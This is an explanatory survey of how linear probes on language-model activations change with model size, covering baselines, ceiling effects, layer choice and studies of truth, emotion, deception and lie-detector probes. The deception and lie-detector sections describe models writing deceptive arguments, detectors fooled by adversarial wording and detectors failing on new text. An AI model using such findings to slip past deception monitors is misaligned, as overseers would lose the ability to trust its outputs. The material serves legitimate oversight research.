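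A network with random weights still passes on information about its input, such as which words it contains. Wilam found a median probe accuracy of 65.3% in the residual stream of an untrained copy of OpenCoder, compared with 50% for shuffled labels. Probes on the units inside its layers reached 80.2%. Extra dimensions may explain part of this gap, since each layer has 6,144 of these units and the residual stream has 2,240 dimensions, although he tested only 31 constructs on the units and 164 on the residual stream. A comparison across model sizes needs an untrained baseline at every size, because a baseline from the smallest model could be too low for the others.

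*Surface features.* A probe will use any difference between the two classes, including length and vocabulary. Florian Braun recommends also training the best possible classifier on the text alone. He estimated how well surface differences could be read from the activations of Pythia models at each layer. For two sets of text from different periods, the estimates varied by up to 29.1 percentage points across layers, so a correction for surface differences has to match the layer as well as the model. Subtracting the correction also adds noise. In tests with models deliberately trained on benchmark questions, his only significant result had a p-value of 0.0075, which rose to 0.0745 once he included the uncertainty in the correction.

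Researchers can project each model's activations onto the same number of random directions, say 512, before fitting the probe. This equalises the probe's capacity but can hide a real improvement. In the example with a small shift in every dimension, projecting from 5,120 dimensions to 512 would reduce the separation along the best direction from 3.58 to about 1.13, the same as in the narrow model. If the concept were in one dimension, the best accuracy would fall from 84% to about 62%, and the wider model would look worse than the narrow one. Principal component analysis, which keeps the directions with the most variance, would do better only if the concept lies along those directions. Researchers could usefully report accuracy with and without projection, and with the number of examples increased in proportion to width.

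*A nonlinear probe.* If a small neural network and a linear probe both improve with size, the larger model has probably made more information about the concept available. If only the linear probe improves, the information was already there and has become more linear. *POOLBENCH* (Agarwal, 2026) compared the two probes on 17 concepts in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and treated a concept as nonlinear if the neural network's AUROC was higher by at least 0.03. On some hard concepts, such as whether a passage expresses causation, both probes were near chance and the neural network did worse because it overfitted. (The paper lists legal formality and negation both as nonlinear and as concepts on which the neural network did worse, which its own rule doesn't allow.) The comparison is therefore useful only when there is enough data to train the nonlinear probe properly.

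### Ceiling effects

A probe that is almost always right has little room to improve. In Wilam's code model, median accuracy was already 99.8% at the first saved checkpoint, after about 4 billion tokens of training, and was 99.9% at both 84 billion and 2 trillion tokens. At least 145 of the 164 constructs scored 99% or more at each of these checkpoints. AUROC was no more informative, with a median of 1.000. A harder task, distinguishing "for" in a loop from "for" in a list comprehension, also reached 99.9% by the first checkpoint.

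The model was still changing over this period. Wilam switched off the internal units that responded most to each construct. At the first checkpoint, this raised the model's prediction error by a median of 0.06 nats (the unit of the training loss) more than switching off random units did. By the end of training, the median difference was 0.40 nats. The probes did not detect this more than sixfold increase in how much the model's predictions depended on those units. These results come from one model at different stages of training, but the same could happen with models of different sizes.

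Gao and colleagues report that labelled activations are often nearly linearly separable, and the accuracy of their tuned probe shows how a ceiling can hide a trend:

| Measure | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 32B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statements about cities, best layer | 99.5% | 99.4% | 98.8% | 99.5% | 99.9% |
| Statements about cities, mean of all layers | 88.1% | 90.9% | 93.5% | 94.4% | 96.5% |
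| Six datasets, best layer | 85.0% | 86.0% | 86.9% | 87.7% | 89.3% |
| Six datasets, mean of all layers | 78.3% | 80.4% | 82.5% | 83.8% | 86.5% |

In Qwen, the separability of statements about cities doesn't improve with model size at the best layer, but the average over layers rises by more than five points. The average can rise because a concept becomes readable in a larger share of the layers, even if it is no more separable at its best layer, so the average isn't simply a better measure. Across all six datasets, both measures rise, and in Qwen the average rises about twice as fast.

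Researchers can avoid the ceiling by choosing harder concepts. In Agarwal's benchmark, six of the 17 concepts, including academic tone and narrative, had AUROCs above 0.90 no matter how she combined the tokens. The six concepts between 0.70 and 0.90 left more room for differences, and testing on a new kind of text would too. Concepts that score near 0.5 in every model are no more useful than those that score near 1.

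Another option is a measure that keeps rising after accuracy has levelled off. Wilam used the probe's margin, the distance of a new example from the boundary. Its median was 3.2 in the untrained model, then 13.8, 16.5 and 14.8 at the three trained checkpoints. But margins depend on the scale of the activations and on the probe's penalty, both of which can change with model size. Scale also affected another result in his study. Over training, the size of the model's response fell for 148 of 169 constructs in raw units, but rose for 144 of them when he divided it by each unit's normal spread. A safer measure for comparing models of different sizes is the gap between the two classes' mean scores on new examples, divided by the standard deviation of the scores within each class. It doesn't depend on the scale of the activations, and it can still differ between two probes that are both right 99%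 of the time.

### Choosing the layer and the token

Comparing models by their best layer's score tends to favour larger models, because they generally have more layers and the best of many noisy scores is usually higher than the best of a few. Suppose a concept has a true AUROC of 0.70 at every layer of every Pythia model, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.02. The best layer would score 0.725 on average in the 70M model, which has 6 layers, and 0.742 in the 12B model, which has 36. Errors at neighbouring layers are correlated in practice, so the bias is probably smaller than in this example.

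Gao and colleagues avoid the bias by choosing the layer on one set of examples and reporting accuracy on another. A deeper model still has more layers to choose from, which is a real advantage if the layers differ. Testing every model at the same six relative depths could remove that advantage too, with six as the limit because Pythia-70M has only six layers. Using a single relative depth is riskier because the best depth may differ between models. When Agarwal chose one layer per model from three candidates, the relative depths were about 0.97 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.67 for Gemma 2 9B and 0.50 for Mistral 7B.

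A passage contains many tokens, so researchers also need a pooling rule to reduce the tokens' activations to one vector. They often use the last token or the mean of all tokens. Agarwal compared 19 rules, and the mean AUROC was 0.764 for the last token and 0.780 for the best rule, which combines windows of tokens. The gap was between 0.042 and 0.113 on the six mid-range concepts. Scores from the last token also varied more between the three models, by 0.026 compared with 0.008 for the best rule. The models come from different families, so this isn't an effect of size, but it shows that a difference of two or three hundredths between models can come from the pooling rule. The method for computing the concept direction mattered more than pooling, with a difference of 0.15 between two common methods.

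The choice of token can also change what the probe detects. Florian Braun argues that if the text includes an answer to a question, activations after the answer partly reflect whether the model would have got it right. Larger models get more answers right, so a probe could improve with size for that reason. Reading the activations just before the answer avoids the problem.

### How much a few sizes can show

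Researchers usually look for a trend by plotting the score against the logarithm of the parameter count. The number of models limits what this plot can show, however many examples each probe uses. If size has no effect, the scores of three models still have a one in six chance of increasing with size at every step, and a one in three chance of either increasing or decreasing at every step. The chance of a perfect order in either direction is one in 12 with four models and one in 60 with five. A study therefore needs at least five model sizes for a perfect order in either direction to be significant at the usual 5% level.

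Fitting a straight line doesn't help much. With three points, the correlation must exceed 0.997 to be significant, compared with about 0.71 for Pythia's eight. It is also hard to infer the shape of a trend from three points. A power law with a constant added has three adjustable numbers, so it can usually pass exactly through all three points, and such a fit would not be evidence for it. The same limits apply to the disputed scaling law for evaluation awareness, which a later section covers.

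Repeating a size comparison in another model family gives better evidence than testing more concepts in the same family. For example, the accuracy of Gao and colleagues' tuned probe, averaged over layers, rose with each increase in Qwen model size on all six datasets. That is good evidence that the 32B model scores higher than the 3B model on these tasks, but all six trends depend on the same three training runs. If one model happened to train well or badly, all six would shift together. Rerunning the probe with different random seeds would not reveal this kind of variation, such as the temporary dip in the Pythia-6.9B truth probe described earlier.

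Finding no significant trend doesn't show that separability persists, since a study with few model sizes or noisy measurements will rarely detect one. To support persistence, a study has to rule out a decline large enough to matter. Agarwal decided before running her experiments that differences below 0.05 AUROC were too small to detect, and used enough examples to detect larger ones. A scale study could use a similar limit and claim persistence only if the whole confidence interval for the change in AUROC from the smallest model to the largest lies above −0.05.

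### A short protocol

1. Choose one family with at least five sizes, and list any differences between them in data, depth and training.
2. Before measuring anything, write down the concept, the token or pooling rule, the relative depths, the main measure and the smallest change that would matter.
3. Use concepts with AUROCs of roughly 0.7 to 0.9 in a mid-sized model, and remove obvious differences in length and vocabulary between the classes.
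4. Tune the probe's penalty separately for each model. Choose the layer on validation examples and report results on others that share no template or subject with the training set.
5. Run the probe with a fixed number of examples, and again with the number in proportion to width.
6. At every size, repeat the procedure with shuffled labels, a control task and an untrained model, and compare the result with a text-only classifier and a nonlinear probe.
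7. Plot the result for each model with an interval that includes refitting the probe, then repeat the ladder in a second family.

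## Probe accuracy on the same task across model sizes

Several studies have repeated a probing task on models of different sizes, though none of the studies below follows the whole protocol above. Probe accuracy usually rises with model size. It rises a lot on some tasks, such as recognising arguments for a wrong answer, and very little on others, because probes on even the smallest models score close to the maximum there.

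### Places, dates and single neurons

In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark used linear probes to look for representations of location and time in Llama 2. They gave the 7B, 13B and 70B models the names of places, historical figures and works of art, and recorded the activation at the last token of each name. They fitted a linear regression to these activations to predict latitude and longitude, or a date. The larger models scored higher on names left out of the fitting, and nonlinear probes did little better than linear ones. Scores were lowest for places in New York City, many of them obscure, where the 70B model also had its biggest advantage. This suggests that size may help mainly by letting a model learn more facts. Predicting a coordinate also leaves more room for improvement than predicting a yes-or-no label, so the trend is less likely to be hidden by scores already near the maximum.

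Gurnee, Neel Nanda and others published a second comparison across model sizes that year, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, which covers more than 100 features in seven Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each probe could use only a few neurons (the units inside each layer), and sometimes only one. On average, larger models concentrated a feature in fewer neurons, but this varied by feature. Some features gained a dedicated neuron only in larger models, some split into several narrower features, and others stayed the same or changed with no clear pattern.

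When a larger model splits a concept across several neurons, a sparse probe can lose accuracy even though the concept is still just as linearly separable. Suppose a small model has one neuron for French text, while a larger one has separate neurons for French news and French fiction. A single-neuron probe for French would be less accurate on the larger model, but a linear probe that adds the two neurons' activations would work as well as before. A decline in a sparse probe's accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a concept has become less linearly separable.

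### Emotion and a possible width threshold

Teo and colleagues tested whether linear probes can distinguish descriptions of pleasant events, such as a message from a crush, from descriptions of unpleasant ones, such as someone failing to turn up. They trained each probe on some emotions and tested it on others, so a probe couldn't succeed just by recognising individual emotions. Accuracy was clearly higher in models with more than about 2,000 dimensions than in narrower ones. They concluded that abstract concepts need a large enough activation space to be linearly represented.

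However, the models come from different families, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of width. The narrow models include GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI trained on about 40 gigabytes of web text, or roughly 10 billion tokens. The wide ones include Llama 2 7B, which Meta trained on 2 trillion tokens. Training on so much more text might improve how a model represents emotion at any width.

Teo and colleagues also plotted each model's activations along the two directions with the most variance. At the last layer, positive and negative examples overlapped in Qwen 0.5B and GPT-2 XL, but formed separate clusters in Qwen 7B and Llama 2 7B. The two Qwen models come closest to a comparison within one family, and they suggest that size has an effect. But two sizes aren't enough to locate a threshold, and the models differ in depth as well as width. A concept can also be perfectly separable along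 a direction with little variance, which may not appear in these plots, so the overlap in the small models doesn't show that a probe would fail on them.

The checkpoint comparison described earlier, between a Pythia model of width 2,048 and a narrower one, would test the threshold better. If width itself matters, the emotion probe should still be more accurate on the wider model.

### Deception in arguments that the models wrote

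*Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest effect of size. Most of the models it covers belong to one family, Qwen2.5, in 1.5B, 3B, 7B and 14B versions. It also covers two reasoning models, of 1.5B and 7B, which the Chinese AI company DeepSeek made by training Qwen2.5 models on the output of its much larger R1 model.

Each model wrote arguments for both right and wrong answers to multiple-choice questions on subjects such as business ethics and nutrition. Boxo and colleagues counted an argument for a wrong answer as deceptive, and trained a logistic regression to classify the arguments from the activation at the last token.

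The probes did no better than chance on the 1.5B models. They reached 70 to 80% accuracy on the 7B and 14B Qwen models, and more than 90% on the 7B reasoning model. Accuracy was near chance in the early layers of every model, peaked about two thirds of the way through, and then declined slightly. Qwen2.5 1.5B and 7B both have 28 layers, so depth can't explain the accuracy gap between them.

Nearly all of the improvement within Qwen came below 7B, and the 14B model did about as well as the 7B one. The 7B reasoning model scored around ten points higher than the ordinary 7B model, which has the same width and depth, so at that size a change in training made more difference than doubling the number of parameters.

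This comparison across model sizes may also reflect more than size, because each model wrote its own arguments. Boxo and colleagues chose this design to train the probes on text like the text they would have to monitor, but the larger models' arguments may simply have been easier to classify. A cleaner test would also run one fixed set of arguments through every model.

The labels may also be less accurate for small models. Qwen 1.5B produced a deceptive argument on request only 66.5% of the time, compared with 79.2% for the 14B model. Boxo and colleagues filtered out arguments that didn't follow the instructions, but even if all the failures had stayed in the data with a "deceptive" label, a perfect detector would have scored about 83% on a balanced set from the 1.5B model and 90% on one from the 14B model. Bad labels could account for several points of the difference between the models,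 but not for a fall to chance accuracy.

Differences in knowledge could explain more of the gap between model sizes. A model that lacks the knowledge to answer a question correctly can argue for a wrong answer without representing it as false, and small models have less knowledge. If so, the gap should shrink on questions that all the models answer correctly when asked directly. Boxo and colleagues also acknowledge that arguing for a wrong answer on instruction may not be real deception.

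The text-only comparison used GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini to judge the same arguments, and GPT-4o was usually 10 to 20 percentage points more accurate. This shows that the text contains clues to the label, at least for a reader who knows the subject, but not whether those clues get stronger with model size. Testing that would require training a text classifier on each model's arguments and subtracting its accuracy from the probe's.

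### Removing the directions one at a time

Boxo and colleagues also tested how much accuracy depends on any single direction. They trained a probe with weights w, removed the part of every activation x that lies along w,

x ← x − ((w · x) / (w · w)) w

and trained a new probe on what was left. They repeated this until the new probes did no better than chance. It took about 20 rounds for Qwen 3B, and nearly 100 for Qwen 14B and the 7B reasoning model. Probes on the smallest models failed quickly, though they had little accuracy to lose in the first place.

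A concept encoded in a single direction can remain detectable after many rounds, because a probe trained on a limited sample never finds that direction exactly. Removing the estimate leaves part of the true direction, which the next probe can use. The number of rounds can therefore exceed the number of directions that encode deception, although Boxo and colleagues interpret it as a count of those directions.

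The earlier example, in which a concept shifts one dimension by 2 standard deviations, shows the size of this effect. Suppose each round estimates a difference-in-means direction from 1,000 new examples per class. At width 512, accuracy starts at 81% and falls to 53% after about 6 rounds. At width 5,120, it starts at 70% and reaches 53% after about 18 rounds, three times as many, even though the concept has one direction in each model.

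In this example, the number of rounds grows roughly as the square root of width. Qwen 3B has a width of 2,048 and Qwen 14B a width of 5,120, so width alone would give the 14B model about 1.5 times as many rounds, but it had about five times as many. The larger model therefore probably has more ways to distinguish the two kinds of argument, but 100 is not a good estimate of how many. Some of these directions may also reflect differences in tone or vocabulary that accompany arguing for a wrong answer.

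### Lies that contradict the prompt

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) gave models of different sizes the same text from DolusChat, a dataset of about 65,000 examples they generated with GPT-4o and other leading models of the time. Each example gives a chatbot some background facts and a user's question, followed by one truthful reply and one deceptive reply that contradicts the facts. The lie detector is a logistic regression on the activation at the end of the reply, always taken from the model's middle layer, so larger models gain no advantage from having more layers to choose from.

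AUROC rose at every step from Llama 1B to 70B:

| Llama 3 model | AUROC | Lie-truth pairs in the wrong order | Estimated share of lies caught at a 1% false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.981 | 1.9% | 73% |
| 3B | 0.989 | 1.1% | 82% |
| 8B | 0.993 | 0.7% | 87% |
| 70B | 0.995 | 0.5% | 91% |

AUROC rises by only 0.014 in total, but the share of lie-truth pairs ranked in the wrong order falls by almost three quarters. Most of the gain came between 1B and 8B, where this share fell by a factor of 2.7, compared with 1.4 between 8B and 70B. The last column converts each AUROC into a detection rate by assuming that the scores of lies and truths follow normal distributions with equal spread. The assumption seems reasonable for the 8B model, whose detector caught about 91% of lies when Cundy and Gleave set it to a 1% false alarm rate. The difference between the 1B and 70B detectors is large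 for someone who has to follow up every alarm.

Greater width is unlikely to explain the improvement. At the standard setting, the probes were trained on about 3,250 examples, which is 1.6 per dimension for the 1B model and 0.4 for the 70B model, so the larger model's probe did better despite having less data per dimension.

It is harder to say how much of the improvement comes from size in general. Cundy and Gleave give one figure per model, with no uncertainty interval, and four results can rise in order by chance. The models are also not fully independent, because Meta made the 1B and 3B models by cutting down the 8B model and then training them partly on the outputs of the 8B and 70B models. Small models made this way may represent lies better than small models trained from scratch, in which case the comparison understates the effect of size.

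The choice of input affected the detector's score more than model size did. Cundy and Gleave also trained a detector on the output of a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts activations into a long list of features, few of which are active at once. They kept about 1,600 features whose descriptions mentioned lying or similar ideas. This detector scored 0.903 on the 8B model, compared with 0.993 for the ordinary one. The gap of 0.09 is more than six times the difference between the 1B and 70B models.

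Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, extended the comparison to Llama 405B and to six Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 32B. AUROC was above 0.98 for every model and tended to rise with size, more clearly in Llama than in Qwen. When set to catch 90% of lies, the detectors wrongly flagged fewer than 3% of truthful replies from each model above 1B. The researchers stored the weights of the three largest Llama models at 4-bit precision so that the 405B model would fit on one server, and confirmed on the 8B and 70B models that this did not affect AUROC.

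These results count against a general width threshold for abstract concepts. Qwen3 0.6B has a width of 1,024, about half the 2,000 dimensions that Teo and colleagues suggest for emotion, and its lie detector still scored above 0.98. The tests differ in difficulty, though, since Teo and colleagues tested their probe on emotions that were not in its training data, while this lie detector was trained and tested on the same kinds of conversation.

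They also look inconsistent with *Caught in the Act*, in which probes for deception failed completely on models more than twice the size of Qwen3 0.6B. The most likely explanation is that the two tasks require different things of the model. In DolusChat, the facts are in the prompt, so the model only has to compare a reply with text it has just read. In *Caught in the Act*, the model has to know the right exam answer to recognise an argument for a wrong one. Wording probably also helps the DolusChat probes, since Cundy and Gleave found that their detector relies partly on the syntax of the reply and that adversarial wording can fool it. A claim that deception becomes linearly separable at some model size therefore has to specify the kind of deception.

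### When the training text comes from elsewhere

The lie detectors did worse when the training and test replies came from different sources, and the drop wasn't always smaller in larger models. Hollinsworth and colleagues had Llama 8B and 70B write their own truthful and deceptive replies to the DolusChat prompts. When they applied the original detector to these replies, AUROC fell. At settings that catch most lies, the 8B detector flagged more than half of the truthful replies as lies.

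They also did the reverse, training a detector on a model's own replies and testing it on the original ones. False alarms increased much more for the 70B model than for the 8B one. The larger model had the worse detector in this test, which a study that trained and tested on replies from one source would have missed. When the training and test replies both came from the model itself, the 70B detector kept a low false alarm rate at settings that catch up to 90% of lies.

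How well detectors transferred to new data also depended on the model's developer. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained detectors on MASK, a benchmark of about 1,000 examples whose prompts pressure a model to lie, and tested them on DolusChat. The detectors transferred fairly well in Llama models, but in Qwen models they flagged more than 30% of truthful replies as lies when set to catch 90% of lies. Detectors in both families had scored above 0.98 when the training and test data matched, so a high score on matched data did not predict how well a detector would transfer.

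### Mistakes in a model's reasoning

Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, studied models that write out their reasoning before giving an answer. They inserted an arithmetic mistake, such as 3 + 4 = 6, near the start of the reasoning and let the model continue. The model often carried the mistake through to a wrong conclusion in its reasoning but then gave the correct answer.

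They paired these runs with ordinary ones in which the reasoning was correct, using 1,000 school maths questions from the GSM8K dataset. Every run in both groups ended with the right answer. They then trained linear probes to detect whether the reasoning had been wrong, using activations averaged over the tokens of the final answer. They tested the probes on GSM8K and on MATH500, a harder problem set not used in training.

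| Model | Base family | AUROC on GSM8K | AUROC on MATH500 | Calibration error on MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.026 |
| R1 8B | Llama | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.022 |
| R1 14B | Qwen2.5 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.012 |
| R1 32B | Qwen2.5 | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.008 |

AUROC shows no trend with model size, but the smallest model already had a perfect score, so larger models could not improve on it. Only the 14B and 32B models share a base family, and both have a width of 5,120, so comparing them cannot show the effect of width. Phan and colleagues also report the score from each model's best layer, which helps push the scores towards 1.

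Calibration error, the average gap between a probe's confidence and its accuracy, fell with each increase in model size on MATH500. This may reflect cleaner separation in larger models, but the models come from three base families, and the error did not fall consistently with size on GSM8K.

The models' behaviour differed far more than their probe scores did. After a mistake was inserted into its reasoning on GSM8K, Qwen3 4B reached the right answer about 20% of the time without openly correcting the mistake, compared with 55% for the 8B model, 77% for the 14B model and 74% for the 32B model. Qwen3 4B often corrected the mistake openly instead.

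The near-perfect scores may also be partly due to style. GPT-5 wrote the passages containing the mistakes, while the models wrote all of the correct reasoning themselves, so a probe could succeed by detecting another model's writing. Phan and colleagues reply that, among runs that follow corrupted reasoning, activations differ between those in which the model recovered and those in which it didn't. This shows that the activations reflect more than style. But those two groups also differ in whether the final answer is right, and the comparison doesn't show which information the original probe used.

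### The ladders compared

| Study | Concept | Family and sizes | Change as models grow | Main controls and gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gurnee and Tegmark | Location and date | Llama 2, 7B to 70B | Rises, most for obscure places | Unseen names and a nonlinear probe |
| Gurnee, Nanda and others | More than 100 features | Pythia, 70M to 6.9B | Fewer neurons per feature on average, but some features split or show no trend | Limits the number of neurons, so doesn't measure full linear separability |
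| Teo and colleagues | Positive or negative emotion | GPT-2, Qwen and Llama 2 mixed | Higher above about 2,000 dimensions | Unseen emotions, but family and training data vary with width |
| Boxo and colleagues | Arguments for wrong answers | Qwen2.5, 1.5B to 14B, plus two DeepSeek models | From chance to 70–80%, then flat from 7B | Text-only judges, but each model wrote its own text |
| Cundy and Gleave | Replies that contradict the prompt | Llama 3, 1B to 70B | AUROC from 0.981 to 0.995 | Same text and relative depth, but no intervals |
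| Hollinsworth and colleagues | Replies that contradict the prompt | Llama 3, 1B to 405B; Qwen3, 0.6B to 32B | Above 0.98 throughout, with a clearer rise in Llama | Tests of numerical precision and of other training text |
| Phan and colleagues | Mistakes in earlier reasoning | Qwen3 4B and R1 8B to 32B, with only two from one base family | No trend, with AUROC of at least 0.996 throughout | A second maths dataset, but the best layer only |

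## Truth directions and how far they carry over to new statements

A probe can do well on held-out examples without detecting the concept if another feature accompanies the concept in both the training and test examples. Truth probes are prone to this because, among statements like "The city of Paris is in France", the true ones also tend to be more probable as text. Marks and Tegmark report a correlation of 0.85 between the truth of such statements and the log probability that Llama 2 70B assigns to them. A probe that detected probable text would therefore do well on new cities but badly on negated statements, where the correlation is −0.63, because the model still assigns a high probability to "France" after "The city of Paris is not in".

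New kinds of statement are a harder test because they break such links. But a low score could mean either that the model has no representation of truth that covers both kinds of statement, or that it has one that the training examples didn't single out.

### The datasets in *The Geometry of Truth*

Marks and Tegmark published the founding study of this question in 2023 and revised it in 2024. They asked whether Llama 2 models have a single representation of truth for statements that differ in topic and structure. To keep the question separate from what the models know, they wrote simple, uncontroversial statements:

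- the locations of cities, and the same statements with "not";
- translations of Spanish words, such as "The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'" (false), and their negations;
- comparisons of numbers between fifty-one and ninety-nine, with 1,980 statements using "larger than" and 1,980 using "smaller than";
- pairs of city statements joined by "and" or "or".

The datasets were built to remove clues that a probe could use instead of truth. For example, each country appears about as often in false city statements as in true ones, so a probe can't succeed by learning that statements ending in "China" are usually true. In the "and" statements, each half is independently true with probability 1/√2, so about half of the full statements are true.

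The study also used three rougher datasets from other researchers, about companies, common claims and miscellaneous facts. A final dataset contains 10,000 texts that make no factual claims. Each text ends in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely, so a probe trained on this dataset learns to detect probable text.

To decide where to read the activations, Marks and Tegmark saved a model's activations on a true statement ("Toronto is in Canada"), then ran the model on a false one ("Chicago is in Canada") and swapped in the saved activations one at a time. Swaps over the statement's last word and full stop made the model much more likely to label the false statement true. They therefore read activations over the full stop, using layer 15 in the 13B model. The 70B model stored a summary at the full stop for statements about cities but not for statements about Spanish words,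 which matters for the interventions below.

### From surface features to a common direction

Marks and Tegmark plotted the number comparisons along the directions in which the activations vary most. In the 7B model, statements clustered by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". In the 13B model, true statements separated from false ones, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements. In the 70B model, both kinds separated along a common direction. As with the emotion plots, a truth direction could exist in the 7B model without showing up in these plots.

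A similar change happens across the layers of the 13B model. In early layers, the direction that separates true from false city statements is opposite to the one for their negations. The two directions are at right angles around layer 12 and align in later layers.

Marks and Tegmark explain these patterns with two features. One is truth, which has the same sign in every dataset. The other is a feature such as "these two words are closely associated", which correlates positively with truth in plain statements and negatively in negated ones. The angle between the datasets' truth directions depends on which feature is stronger.

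Suppose that the step from false to true is (1, b) for plain statements and (1, −b) for negated ones. The first coordinate is truth and the second is association. If activations vary within each class with a standard deviation of 0.15 in every direction, difference-in-means probes would have these AUROCs:

| Strength of association (b) | Trained and tested on plain statements | Trained on plain, tested on negated | Trained on both, tested on negated |
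|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

When b falls by a third, the probe trained on plain statements goes from being wrong on almost all negated statements to being right on most of them. An abrupt improvement in transfer between two model sizes could therefore come from a gradual change in the activations. In all three rows the model has a direction that works for both kinds of statement, but a probe trained only on plain statements doesn't find it reliably.

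### Transfer at 7B, 13B and 70B

Marks and Tegmark trained each probe on one or two datasets and tested it on all the true/false datasets. They compared logistic regression, the difference in means, and contrast-consistent search, a method that needs no labels. It takes pairs of statements with opposite truth values and looks for a direction along which the two statements' activations are far apart.

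Probes transferred better in the larger models. In the 13B and 70B models, all three methods scored over 95% on Spanish translations after training only on number comparisons, which share neither topic nor wording with the translations. The difference in means did worse than the other two methods in the 7B model and about as well in the larger ones. At 70B, however, it transferred poorly after training on cities and their negations, and Marks and Tegmark could not explain why.

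Adding negated statements about cities to the plain ones in the training data improved the probes' average accuracy, mostly because they did better on negated statements about Spanish translations. Adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" ones helped too, although neither kind resembles most of the test sets. We would expect both gains under the two-feature explanation, since the association feature cancels out when the training data includes both positive and negative correlations between it and truth.

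Probes trained on probable and improbable text did well on plain Spanish translations, where truth and text probability correlate at 0.95. They did worse than chance on some datasets where the correlation is negative. The truth probes must therefore use something besides text probability.

### Interventions at 13B and 70B

Marks and Tegmark tested whether the models use these directions by giving the models two labelled examples and then a Spanish translation to label "TRUE" or "FALSE". They added a probe's direction to the models' activations at the end of false statements and subtracted it at the end of true ones.

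They measured the result with the normalised indirect effect (NIE). Let PD be the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE", averaged over statements. PD⁺ is its value for true statements, PD⁻ its value for false ones, and PD⁻* its value for false ones after the intervention. Then

NIE = (PD⁻* − PD⁻) / (PD⁺ − PD⁻)

For example, if PD is 0.6 for true statements and −0.4 for false ones, and the intervention raises the PD for false statements to 0.1, the NIE is 0.5 / 1.0 = 0.5. An NIE of 0 means no effect and 1 means a complete effect, although values can exceed 1. The formula for making true statements false is the same with the signs swapped.

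| Training data | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference in means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations | Difference in means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
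| Cities and negations | Contrast-consistent search | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Larger than | Logistic regression | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Larger than | Difference in means | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| Larger and smaller than | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| Larger and smaller than | Difference in means | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Larger and smaller than | Contrast-consistent search | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.57 | 1.02 |
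| Probable text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Probable text | Difference in means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

Whether truth directions have more effect in the larger model depends on the method used to find them. With cities as the training set, the effect of the logistic regression direction rises from 0.13 to 0.55 and from 0.19 to 0.99 in the two kinds of intervention. The effect of the difference-in-means direction falls from 0.77 to 0.58 in one kind and barely changes in the other. Averaged over the four true/false training sets and both kinds of intervention, the effect rises for both methods, from 0.24 to 0.79 for logistic regression and from 0.72 to 0.83 for the difference in means.

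Part of the rise for logistic regression may come from the length of the added vector. Marks and Tegmark scale each direction so that adding it raises its own probe's score for the average false training statement to the score for the average true one. For the difference in means, this gives the difference vector θ itself. For logistic regression, it gives the projection of θ onto the probe's weights, which is shorter than θ unless the two are parallel. If their cosine similarity is 0.4, the added vector is 40% as long as θ and moves the activation only 16% as far in θ's direction. Logistic regression could therefore score higher at 70B because its probe weights are closer in direction to θ, even if truth has no more influence on the output. The weights may be closer because features interfere less with one another in that model.

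The smaller rise for the difference in means comes entirely from training on both kinds of number comparison. Without that training set, the average is 0.83 at 13B and 0.82 at 70B. Marks and Tegmark found it surprising that adding "smaller than" weakened the interventions at 13B while making the probe more accurate. This is probably because the two sets separate in opposite directions at 13B, so much of the difference in means cancels when they are pooled. A shorter vector has less effect when added, but its length doesn't affect the probe's accuracy. At 70B the two directions are similar, so little cancels and the results are almost the same with or without "smaller than".

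At 70B, the direction for probable text was better than the cities direction at making the model treat false statements as true (0.68 compared with 0.58), even though it is a poor truth probe. This test can't fully separate an effect of truth from an effect of probability, because true Spanish translations are nearly always more probable than false ones. An intervention on negated translations would separate them better. The 70B model also doesn't seem to summarise Spanish translations at the full stop, so shifting activations there may understate how much it uses its truth direction.

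Finally, the table has no results for the 7B model. It therefore gives a comparison between two models, and not a trend.

### Larger models and more abstract concepts

Marks and Tegmark conclude that models represent increasingly general concepts as they grow. They say small models represent surface features, mid-sized ones represent ideas such as close association, and large ones also represent truth. The transfer results are stronger evidence for this than the interventions are. Missing knowledge is also a less likely explanation here than it was for the arguments about exam questions in the previous section, because the statements are easy and the three models had broadly the same training data.

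But the evidence comes from only three sizes of one model family, too few to establish a trend. The statements are also so simple that a probe for "widely believed" or "easy to verify" would get the same scores as a probe for truth. Ravfogel and colleagues' toy model of how truth encodings arise also leaves open whether different kinds of fact would share a direction.

### Negation in newer models

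Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) come closest to a replication in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*. They trained probes on plain statements about six topics, including cities, inventors and chemical symbols, and tested them on negations of the same statements. They counted a topic as a success if the AUROC was above 0.5.

| Model | Topics on which probes transferred to negations |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
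| Llama 2 13B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
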